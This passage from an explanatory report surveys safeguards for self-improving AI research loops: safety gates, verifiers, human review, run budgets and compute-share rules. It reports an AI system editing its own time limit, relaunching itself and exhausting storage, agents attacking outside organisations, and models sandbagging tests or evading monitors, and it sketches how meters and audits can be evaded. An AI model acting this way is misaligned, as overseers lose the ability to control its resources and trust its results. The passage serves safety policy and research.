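The first keeps the total risk finite. The second requires acceptances of safe changes to continue without end, since a gate that rejects everything would meet the first condition and be useless. (A safe change is not necessarily an improvement, so the second condition is a generous measure of progress.)

The difficulty comes from overlap. If some safe changes and some unsafe ones produce the same test results, a classifier that judges by those results can't accept the former without accepting the latter. Making it stricter lowers both rates together. Scrivens expresses the connection as:

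TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β

C and β are constants that depend on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap, and β is less than 1. If δₙ = 0.01/n², β = 0.75 and C = 3, the total risk is 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.016. The acceptance rate for safe changes is at most 3 × (0.01/n²)^0.75, or about 0.095/n^1.5. Summed over all steps, this means that even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept at most about 0.25 changes in total, on average.

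This calculation works because the error rate falls quickly enough. If δₙ falls as 1/nᵖ, the upper limit on safe acceptances has a finite sum only when p × β is greater than 1. In the example, the product is 1.5. With p = 1.2 and the same β, it would be 0.9, and the sum would grow forever, so it would not limit the total number of safe acceptances. If the safe and unsafe changes overlap in the right way, the theorem often allows a larger β, which can avoid this problem but requires a larger C.

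The argument fails for error rates that fall even more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), and Scrivens concedes that the best possible classifier may then meet both conditions. The theorem therefore shows that every classifier must eventually either become unsafe or stop accepting changes under a large and natural family of risk schedules, but not under all of them. The work is a single-author preprint, and no peer-reviewed version or published reply appears to exist yet.

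### How much the theorem matters for real loops

Real loops end, so Scrivens also gives a limit for runs of fixed length. Scrivens assumes that test results follow normal distributions, that safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, and that the values of δₙ add up to 1 over the run. The best classifier can then accept about 9 safe changes in 100 steps and about 87 in a million steps.

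A finite run alone does little to avoid this problem. By the same formula, the gate can accept only about 2.4% of safe changes over a run of 700 steps. If Karpathy's 20 useful changes had all been safe, such a gate would have kept about 0.5 of them on average.

The sum of δₙ treats every proposal as unsafe, so the limit is much less severe if unsafe proposals are rare. If only 7 of the 700 proposals were unsafe and the developers would tolerate one false acceptance on average, the gate could accept about 47% of safe changes and keep nine or ten of the 20. A test that separated safe and unsafe changes by three standard deviations would also help, because the gate could then accept about half of the safe ones even under the original, stricter allowance. For a run of ordinary length, how much the limit matters in practice depends on how often the loop proposes unsafe changes and how well the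 tests can recognise them.

Scrivens also tested 18 classifier gates in a companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). Most of the work used a neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. About 81% of random changes to the parameters made the network unsafe, and the classifiers had to pick out the safe changes. All 18 failed the two conditions. One gate that Scrivens retrained every 50 steps avoided most unsafe changes only because it rejected everything after step 42.

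These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. A classifier with a constant error rate above zero automatically fails the first condition, because its errors add up without limit in an endless run. In one test with artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and still failed. Accepting 18.5% of unsafe changes would be far too many for a dangerous system, but a much worse gate would get the same pass-or-fail result.

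### Verifying a property directly

Scrivens argues that a gate can escape the theorem if it proves that a change is safe, where a classifier only estimates it. The example is a ball verifier. It starts from a set of parameters that developers have already shown to be safe, with a margin m, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle. L is an upper limit on how much the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The verifier accepts any new parameters that are closer to the original than:

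r = m / L

Within that distance, the path cannot shift by more than m, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle in any situation the original check covered. The verifier needs no examples of unsafe changes, and if m and L are correct, it never accepts an unsafe change.

In the robot experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, giving a radius of about 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 changes that Scrivens tried within a run, and every one was safe. This perfect result came partly from making the task easier, because the changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones in the classifier tests. A typical change from the classifier tests would have landed about 0.155 away from the original parameters, more than 20 times the permitted distance, and the verifier would have rejected it.

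A loop can travel further by moving to the edge of the safe region, rerunning the full safety check and drawing a new region around the new position. Scrivens did this 42 times in 200 steps of training on the 7.6-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B and found no safety violations. The guarantee was weaker than for the robot because L was an estimate with a safety factor, not a proven upper limit. The verifier only keeps a model close to one that passed the safety check, so it can't catch violations that the check misses. A stricter set of 50 test prompts caught 20 violations that the simpler check had missed.

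Neither the theorem nor the ball verifier carries over directly to loops that rewrite their scaffold. Both deal with parameters that can change by tiny amounts, but code changes in discrete steps, and a one-character edit can alter everything a program does. A gate for code could instead require a formal proof that each change is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate would never accept a bad change if its rules of proof were sound, but it would miss infinitely many good ones. For a language-model agent, it would probably be more realistic to prove a narrow property, such as that the new code cannot write to the evaluator's files, and to test everything else.

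### Human approval as a gate

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed red lines for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Read strictly, this would rule out an agent that rewrites its own scaffold while its developers are asleep, even if every change passed an automatic test.

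A person can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. The impossibility proof by Moser and colleagues doesn't cover gates that consult a human, so it doesn't settle whether those gates can work. People also make mistakes, and if a reviewer sees the same ambiguous results as a classifier, the trade-off that Scrivens describes applies to the reviewer too. Human approval adds most when the reviewer has other evidence, such as the code itself or a fresh experiment.

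The amount of work to check may be the biggest obstacle. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, considers 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or about 10¹² tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about 10⁸ words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Lermen expects this ratio to reach about a million after four years if the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing capacity.

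However, a reviewer who approves changes does not need to read everything that led to them. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments but kept only 20 changes. If each of Lermen's 10,000 agents asked for approval of one change a day, the same thousand people could spend about 34 minutes on each. That is enough time to read a short change and its test results, but probably not to understand a complicated one or repeat the experiments behind it.

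The reviewers would also depend on summaries, many of which another AI system would have to write. Lermen doubts that developers can rely on this system, because building a trustworthy overseer is an unsolved part of alignment research. People also tend to check less carefully after several rounds of good results, so a reviewer who has approved a hundred harmless changes may approve the next one almost automatically.

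Asking for approval less often may give better results than asking every time. Liu and colleagues compared seven levels of human involvement in AutoResearchClaw on ten research topics. Stepping in at a few important points, such as the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment, produced better papers than either full automation or approval at every stage. The comparison measured paper quality, so it can't show that selective approval is safer, but it does suggest where to use reviewers' limited time. For self-modification, human review is most needed for changes that affect permissions, logging or the evaluator, and for changes that raise ability by an unusual amount. An automatic gate could handle the rest, with a person checking a random sample of its decisions.

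## Capping the time, money and compute of each run

A run budget only requires measuring the time, money and compute a run uses and stopping it at a fixed limit. Unlike classifiers and self-modification gates, it doesn't depend on judging whether a proposal is dangerous or a change is safe, so nobody has to interpret the loop's plans.

A budget is useful even against failures that nobody foresaw. However a loop with a $30 budget goes wrong, it can waste only about $30, provided the meter counts whatever it is wasting. The end of the budget also gives people a natural point to review the results before paying for more.

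### The AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that took machine-learning projects from an idea to a finished paper for about $15 each. Its developers gave each experiment a time limit. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four.

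*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes two other runs that went wrong. In one, the system added a command that made its script launch itself again, and the copies multiplied until a person stepped in. In the other, it saved a copy of the model after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

These incidents are weak evidence that the system was trying to escape control. Its job was to edit the experiment script, which appears to have contained the time limit, and it may have treated the timeout as one more error to fix. Whatever the motive, a budget limit will not hold if the agent can edit it. The developers had barely isolated the system from the computer it ran on, and they recommended running it in a container with restricted internet access and a storage limit.

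*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a later research system that enforces the same limit more firmly. The container, not the experiment script, ends any experiment after 7,200 seconds (two hours) and keeps whatever files the experiment had saved. The limit applies to each debugging attempt, so ten attempts could still take 20 hours. The instructions tell an agent that runs short of time to use less data and say so, but not to change the method. Without this rule, a tight limit could encourage an agent to replace a sound experiment with a meaningless one that runs faster.

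### What a budget can count

The AI Scientist's three failures used up different resources, and a time limit on each process would probably not have stopped the copying or the storage problem. Most designs therefore combine several limits.

| Limit | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time (time on an ordinary clock) | Experiments that never finish | Many processes running side by side |
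| Tokens | Endless reasoning and repeated model calls | Training code that calls no language model |
| Money | Heavy use of paid models and services | Computers that the organisation already owns |
| GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour) | Large training runs | Work on ordinary processors or outside services |
| Storage | Runaway logs and saved models | Computation that saves very little |
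| Child processes | Scripts that keep launching copies | One very expensive process |

A spending limit can leave out much of the AI use in a run. *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents judge research ideas, limits the model that writes the experiment code to 60 calls and $6. The test deliberately lets the experiment itself send as many prompts to open models as fit within its time limit on one graphics processor. The $6 limit is therefore almost no guide to how much AI the whole experiment uses.

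A time limit also has to define which hours count. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026) tests whether agents can build models of El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. An agent has six hours for all three phases of the work, and the clock can stop when the model provider has an outage. Unlimited pauses would create a loophole, so they can total at most six hours, and the run ends after 18 hours of real time, whatever caused the delay.

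Some limits have little effect because agents stop before reaching them. *ReplicationBench* (2025) gave agents six hours and five million tokens to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. Most runs ended early, with the agent claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it could not overcome. To know whether a budget is restraining a loop, a developer therefore has to check how often runs reach it.

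### Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

The program that measures spending should run outside the agent's container, under an account the agent can't use, and it should be able to end the run without the agent's cooperation. It also has to control the only route to the resource it measures. Otherwise, an agent that finds a second credential for a paid model can spend money that the program doesn't count.

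In the automated psychology studies by Wehr and colleagues, the coding agent sets its own time limit for each piece of code, up to a fixed maximum. This flexibility is useful because some statistical models need much longer than others and research time is hard to predict. Data analysis took about eight and a half hours per study on average, with a standard deviation of more than three hours. The system also monitors storage continuously, slows down excessive calls to outside services, and limits how many rounds of work its agents can do.

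Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, divide the money by purpose. Their benchmark asks an agent, called the researcher, to design a test that ranks other AI models in roughly the same order as established benchmarks do. The researcher has three hours and two separate allowances:

- $100 pays for its own thinking and tool use.
- $100 pays for trying out draft questions on other models.

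After the researcher submits its test and can no longer change it, a third budget of $120 pays to run the test on 13 models, with at most $30 for any one model. The researcher's test calls, including retries, go through a metered gateway.

Separate budgets for deliberation and testing stop the AI researcher from spending its testing money on deliberation. A separate budget for safety checks would also be useful in a self-improving loop. With a single budget, the system might skip the checks to pay for more experiments. If the developers reserve money for the checks, skipping them doesn't free up any for experiments.

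The final budget was $120. Thirteen models at $30 each would cost $390, so the designs had to average about $9 per model. The test designed by Claude Fable 5 ran out of money with 19 of 39 scores missing. The cap controlled the cost but left a partial result that could mislead anyone who didn't know why it was incomplete. When the budget stops a run, the results should include that reason and a list of the missing work.

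### The Infinity Machine's $30 runs

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose budget meter sits in a "kernel", a part of the system that the agent cannot write to. The kernel also holds the scoring code and the hidden test data. In October 2026, Ganesan launched three fully autonomous runs, each capped at $30. Given a goal in plain language, the system had to choose an open problem, write a program to score solutions, search for a better solution and report the result.

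The first run took 1 hour 42 minutes and cost $9.86. The system chose a problem about error-correcting codes, which was to find the largest set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable after any two bits go missing. The agent that set up the task gave the record as 215 words.

As a first safeguard, a separate agent audited the task before the search began and found that the record was out of date, because somebody had already published a set of 223 words. Without this audit, the system could have rediscovered a known answer and announced it as a breakthrough. As a second safeguard, an agent that had never seen the scoring program wrote its own and confirmed that the final answer was a valid set of 223 words, which tied the published result.

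The audits and the final check cost $2.09, about a fifth of the total. The other two runs also ended in ties and cost $7.59 and $9.97, so the $30 cap never stopped a run. The $7.59 run contained a serious mistake that every check missed. Its scoring range was reversed, so a record-breaking solution would have scored worse than the existing record. A spending limit could not have revealed the mistake, because this was the cheapest of the three runs.

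Earlier experiments with the Infinity Machine show why a budget may need more than one level. The system had a budget for each session, but reaching it only prevented new agents from starting. One agent that was already running worked for 40 minutes and spent $7.15, pushing a $10 session to $13.88. Ganesan then added a cap for each agent, $4 by default, which the kernel checks before every call to the model. An agent can still go slightly over, because the kernel does not interrupt a call that has begun. Five of the 104 agent runs in the main experiments reached this cap.

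The meter also did not count some costs. In a project to train a small language model, calls to Claude cost $9.47 and renting the graphics processor cost roughly another $25 or more, so the cap on model calls covered only about a quarter of the spending. A separate limit at the cloud provider eventually stopped the project.

### A cap per run or a cap on the whole tree

A loop that can start other loops can multiply its spending without any single run breaking its limit. Suppose, as an illustration, that a $30 run starts two offshoots, each with a fresh budget equal to a fraction f of its parent's. Each offshoot then starts two more on the same terms. If every run spends its full budget, the total is:

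30 × (1 + 2f + (2f)² + (2f)³ + …)

Each generation costs 2f times as much as the one before. At f = 0.4, the generations cost $30, $24, $19.20 and so on, and the total approaches $150. At f = 0.6, they cost $30, $36, $43.20 and so on. The first ten generations cost more than $775 in total, and the total keeps growing.

The second case would be easy to miss in a list of individual runs, because by the tenth generation each of the 512 new runs has a budget of only about 30 cents. Each offshoot has a lower cap than its parent, but the number of runs grows faster than their budgets shrink. If each run instead starts k offshoots, the total stays finite only when k × f is less than 1.

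With a shared pool, the original run and all its descendants draw on the same $30, so their total spending can't exceed that amount no matter how many descendants the loop creates or how it divides the money. To enforce this, the meter has to link each process to its original run, and new processes must not be able to open their own accounts.

*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes a system that explores several research ideas at once, using a shared pool of experiments. The developers fix the total number of experiments and the number of branches, and each branch gets an equal share. With 120 experiments and 12 branches, for example, each branch would get ten. A planning agent decides how many branches to run at the same time. It could run four and look at the results before choosing the next four, but it can't create a thirteenth. If an audit finds that a branch cheated, the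 system discards the result and doesn't give back the experiments, so cheating doesn't lead to extra attempts.

One faulty branch can use up a shared budget before the others have done any work. The best arrangement is probably a cap on the whole tree with smaller caps inside it. EvalResearchBench does this in its final assessment, with a $120 limit on the total and a $30 limit that stops one model from using all of it.

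### Detecting agents that misuse compute

A loop can also stay within its budget but spend the money on something its developers never approved. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this possibility. It defines two thresholds and recommends safeguards that developers should have ready before reaching each one. The proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government.

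The first threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. To test for it, imagine that the company must either stop using AI agents in its software research or lay off half its software engineers and researchers. It has crossed the threshold if giving up the agents would cost it more productivity. Clymer and colleagues make two recommendations for this stage:

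1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe. They should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.
2. Developers should have robust tools to detect internal AI agents that are seriously misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.

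The second threshold is the point at which AI agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities, with little compute and little human help. "Rapidly" means within about a year, and "catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The human help would come from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Two further recommendations apply here:

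3. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems they use only internally.
4. Developers should have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software such as model weights.

The thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one does not require a company to stop. The proposal gives no specific measurement for the second threshold and says AI may never reach it. It still urges companies to start preparing, because most safety practices take more than two years to put in place.

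The second recommendation is the most relevant to run budgets. Clymer and colleagues worry that an agent could take computing power meant for ordinary experiments and use it to look for ways around its monitors, copy itself to other machines or tamper with training data. They suggest measures including monitoring, internal security and compute limits on experiments. They also recommend a plan for restricting an agent's access when developers detect suspicious activity, and for shutting it down if necessary. Unless there is strong evidence that the model is trustworthy, these measures must work even when it deliberately tries to defeat them. Meeting that standard is much harder than stopping the AI Scientist from editing its own timeout.

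Limits on each experiment make unapproved computer use easier to detect because developers can compare actual use with what was approved. If a cluster used 1,000 GPU-hours in a day and approved runs account for only 900, somebody needs to explain the other 100. But this comparison would not reveal an agent that used an approved 100 GPU-hours for a different purpose. To detect that, developers have to monitor what the code is doing, which requires the judgements about content that a simple budget avoids.

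### Quantity and danger

The main objection to run budgets is that they limit how much research is done, while the danger depends on what the research finds. One of the Infinity Machine's agents spent 42 minutes and $0.60 on a problem in quantum information and beat the published record. That result was harmless, but a dangerous discovery could cost just as little, in which case a $30 cap would not prevent it.

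The strength of this objection depends on how many attempts a dangerous result takes. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A $30 budget gives about a 3% chance of at least one success, while a $3,000 budget gives about 95%, so a low cap greatly reduces the danger. If the first attempt is likely to succeed, a cap does almost nothing, and preventing harm depends on subject screens and limits on what the agent can access.

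The second threshold in Clymer and colleagues' proposal covers a similarly wide range. They define "little compute" as less than 100 times what leading developers use to train a model, a limit far above any run budget described here. Ordinary run budgets would block a route to catastrophic capabilities that needed close to that much compute, but they might not block a long series of software improvements that each needed little.

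Like the hourly limit on Karpathy's loop, a dollar budget becomes looser as research gets cheaper. If the cost of an experiment halved every six months, $30 would buy as much research after two years as $480 did at the start. The cap would have to fall to about $1.90 to keep the amount of research constant. Developers could estimate the right figure by rerunning a fixed set of research tasks every few months and recording what they cost. Companies may not want to lower the cap, since they usually make research cheaper so that they can do more of it for the same money.

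A gate that compares each version of a loop only with the previous one can miss a gradual rise in cost, just as it can miss a gradual fall in safety. The Infinity Machine's self-modification gate rejects any change that makes the system cost more than 1.5 times as much to run. Under this rule, it rejected a new set of instructions that doubled the cost while raising a test score from 0.927 to 0.944, a gain small enough to be chance. But five successive changes that each raised the cost by 50% would all pass, and the system would end up about 7.6 times as expensive. The developers would still need an absolute limit on each run and its offshoots. That limit would not restrict how many separate runs a company starts, so company-wide rules on compute would have to cover this.

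## Limiting how much of a company's compute goes to automated AI research

A company that launches 10,000 research runs a day, each capped at $30, can spend almost $110 million a year on them without any run exceeding its cap. Useful results can also go into the company's next model, which is then used for the next 10,000 runs. Some researchers therefore conclude that the company as a whole is the self-improving loop and that limits should apply to it.

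A compute allocation rule limits automated AI research by setting how much of a company's computing power goes to each purpose. AI companies use their processors to train new models, run experiments, and run finished models to answer requests, which is called inference. Inference for customers earns money but does little directly to improve the next model. If a rule reserves most of the compute for customers, less is left for research, however many agents the company has and however it splits their work into runs. How much this would slow progress is disputed, because better ideas can partly make up for lost compute.

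### How "pacing" became a policy idea

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

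The letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Dean Ball, one of the signers, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, according to a comment of his that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026).

The signers turned to the government partly because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models this problem as a game between two companies whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 468* (2026), companies with little trust in each other keep racing until the disaster happens, while rational companies with a lot of trust almost certainly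 stop. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because each company finds it easier to wait and see whether its rival stops first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when monitoring is quite fast. A legal limit would avoid much of this waiting by applying to both companies at once.

Amodei made his own case in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Two developments changed his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside organisations during a test, among them the AI company Hugging Face. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies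 spent it on safety. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other rules get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a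 slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The most detailed proposal for a compute limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency, so that AI projects would stop hiding their work from one another. Some critics saw the plan as hostile to growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks of AI to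 benefit from it.

A treaty could take years, so in August the group turned to what the US could do alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) presents four options as tentative, after less than a week's work on them.

| Option | What it limits | Who checks | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause, with all compute serving customers | All training and research on new models | Auditors inside the company | Stockpiling training data for later |
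| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | The compute left for making models more capable | Auditors inside the company, and anyone who reads the published research | Having a customer generate training data and send it back |
| Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | The ability of the models that do the research | Auditors who examine what each model is used for | Misusing exemptions for testing or safety work |
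| A ceiling on risk, such as 1% a month | The estimated chance of catastrophe | A panel of independent risk assessors | Pressing the assessors to accept low estimates |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and move towards the harder ones. It sees the pause as a stopgap that the government could skip if catastrophic abilities still seemed far enough away. It would then use either the minimum shares or the age rule, but not both, although the age rule could include a minimum for published safety research. The group thinks a risk ceiling would be the best option if the government could run it well. It says it has examined the age rule in less depth than the others.

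A company could still make some progress during the pause. It could not train a new frontier model, and would have to leave idle any processors it could not use for customers, but its engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply. When the pause ended, the company would have better software and perhaps a store of training data ready to use.

### What the 70% and 25% minimums would do

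After the two minimums, 5% of the company's compute remains for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that work on them. Some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes this effect is worth another 5%, so capabilities research gets the equivalent of 10%.

If the company had previously spent 60% of its compute on such research, the rule would cut this by a factor of six. This assumes that a fifth of the safety compute also helps capabilities. If none of it did, the factor would be twelve, and if half did, it would be about 3.5.

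A fixed percentage also allows more compute as the company grows. If total compute doubled every year, 10% of it would match the original 60% after about two years and seven months. For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure what the companies' best models can do, including models they use only internally, and to raise the minimums if progress is still too fast. It suggests a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, plus some private tests to make cheating harder. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests on purpose. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether its scores jump.

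The AI Futures Project models the effect of the minimums starting when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They agree that strict limits should be in place by then, but disagree about whether to impose them today. They also concede that a constant share provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would prefer to have it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AI is good enough to help with safety research.

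### Separating safety research from capability research

Requiring a company to use a minimum amount of its compute for safety research would tempt it to relabel other work as safety. Because so much AI research advances both safety and capabilities, a regulator would struggle to judge which experiments count, and the company's own researchers will usually understand them better than the regulator does.

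The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this judgement by requiring the company to publish the code and results from its safety compute. Auditors would check that it had done so. If the company used that compute to improve its models, it would pay for all the work and its competitors would get the results for free, so it would have little reason to cheat. Outsiders could also spot the worst cases of cheating.

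Publication could also make the safety research less useful. The company's newest model may be the best place to study a dangerous behaviour, but the company won't want to publish code that reveals how it built that model. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, approved by the auditors in advance or case by case, while ensuring that any capability advances are still published. The minimum would start at perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research, and rise to 25% once the rules worked.

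Requiring publication seems to address competition within the US better than competition with other countries, because foreign companies can read the published work too. The AI Futures Project accepts this for AI research in general, and its version of a purely domestic rule would require companies to publish only safety work. It considers another option competitive with publication, in which companies keep their safety research private and auditors estimate how much it helps their main models. That would protect trade secrets, but it would bring back the difficult judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

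### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

The age rule limits which models can use a company's compute for research, not how much compute the company can use. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred version, a model could help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the minimum shares, this would allow faster progress while models are weak and slow progress more when they are strong.

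The public would also get to use each model before the company's own AI researchers could, if the company released it within nine months. This is nearly the opposite of Musk's suggestion, under which research would continue while the public waited. The rule would delay the point at which a model capable of sabotaging AI research could do so. It might also appeal to people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast, because if they are right, the newest model adds little to research and the company loses little by waiting to use it.

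Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. In a November 2026 post, Amodei announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, as The Standard reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

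If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast the research became. A 90-day wait would allow about four a year, and a nine-month wait four in three years. Two weeks makes little difference while a new generation still takes months to build, but it would matter much more if a model could produce its successor in days. Older models could continue the research during any of these waits.

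Auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. A model that repairs a company's billing software clearly does not count, but one that speeds up a data-processing program might, because the program could serve customers, training or both. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw this line. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

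### Limiting the risk itself

Slowing progress is only a rough substitute for lowering risk. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it should take that model out of service rather than keep working with it at half speed. A ceiling on risk would reward the company for doing the right thing in each case, and would let it continue at full speed when there was strong evidence that this was safe.

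Under this option, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that each company will create over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates in a weighted average and require the company to keep its estimated risk under a limit. Companies would have a reason to use designs that are easier for people to monitor, even if they cost more to run, and to write plans for events such as a model turning out more capable than expected.

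In an example from the AI Futures Project, assessors estimate that going from fully automated programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the US. For three leading companies, this gives an average limit of about 1% takeover risk per company per month.

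The 1% monthly limit suits a period of 18 months, in which three companies with independent risks at that limit would create a total risk of about 42%. But the rule is meant to slow progress, which could lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and it would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. A monthly limit therefore needs a cap on total risk as well.

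The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% a month is an extraordinary amount of risk to permit. That is about one in 73,000 per hour. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, which is nearly 14,000 times lower, even though a plane crash is a far smaller disaster.

It is also doubtful that anyone can estimate these risks well enough to enforce the rule. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published an independent assessment of several companies, but it contained no numerical estimate of risk. Enforcing a ceiling would require several groups that can produce such estimates and defend them against companies with a lot of money at stake. Companies might also neglect long-term safety research under a ceiling, since they could meet each month's limit with short-term precautions.

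### Checking where the compute goes

Measuring the share of a company's compute that goes to automated AI research requires more than a record of processor use. Such a record doesn't distinguish inference for customers from inference for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers for the company to score and train on.

With a 70–25–5 split, a company could double its direct research compute, from 5% to 10% of the total, by using one-fourteenth of its customer compute for research and labelling it as customer traffic. Auditors would therefore need to trace workloads to real customers with some precision and check that customers were not sending training data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on their customers' data.

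According to the paper, auditors working inside the companies would probably be enough to enforce a domestic rule, and protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Technical checks could make cheating harder. For instance, special hardware can certify which program is running, and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a claim about a computation is true without revealing its details. An international agreement would need stronger measures, such as devices that monitor the network inside a data centre, because a government could tamper with the equipment or hide whole data centres.

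Embedded evaluators already work at AI companies, but they probably lack some of the access they would need to check a limit on compute share. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An auditor who cannot see the training code could miss mislabelling that lets a company exceed the limit.

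### Preparing to slow down without doing it yet

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is more cautious in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). It considers the risks serious but uncertain, and worries about losing the benefits of faster progress, such as new treatments for disease. Its 23 recommendations would give the government the option to slow AI research, but none requires a company to reduce its research compute.

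The recommendations fall into seven areas:

- Two would make companies disclose more about automated AI research and how they manage its risks.
- Three would improve the government's own expertise, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.
- One asks that centre to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI ability.
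- Six would develop ways to verify what AI hardware is doing, through a consortium of government and industry, shared test equipment, prizes and a data centre built to be fully verifiable.
- Two would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.
- Seven would extend the US lead in AI.
- Two would prepare for cooperation with China and other countries.

If slowing down became necessary, the institute would first specify which research activities are too dangerous above a certain threshold. Companies that crossed it would have incentives to move people and compute towards serving customers, building new applications, and doing research on safety or society's defences. These are much the same uses as under the 70% and 25% minimums, but the shift would happen only after a company crossed the threshold, and the shares would not be fixed. Progress could still be much faster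 than it is today.

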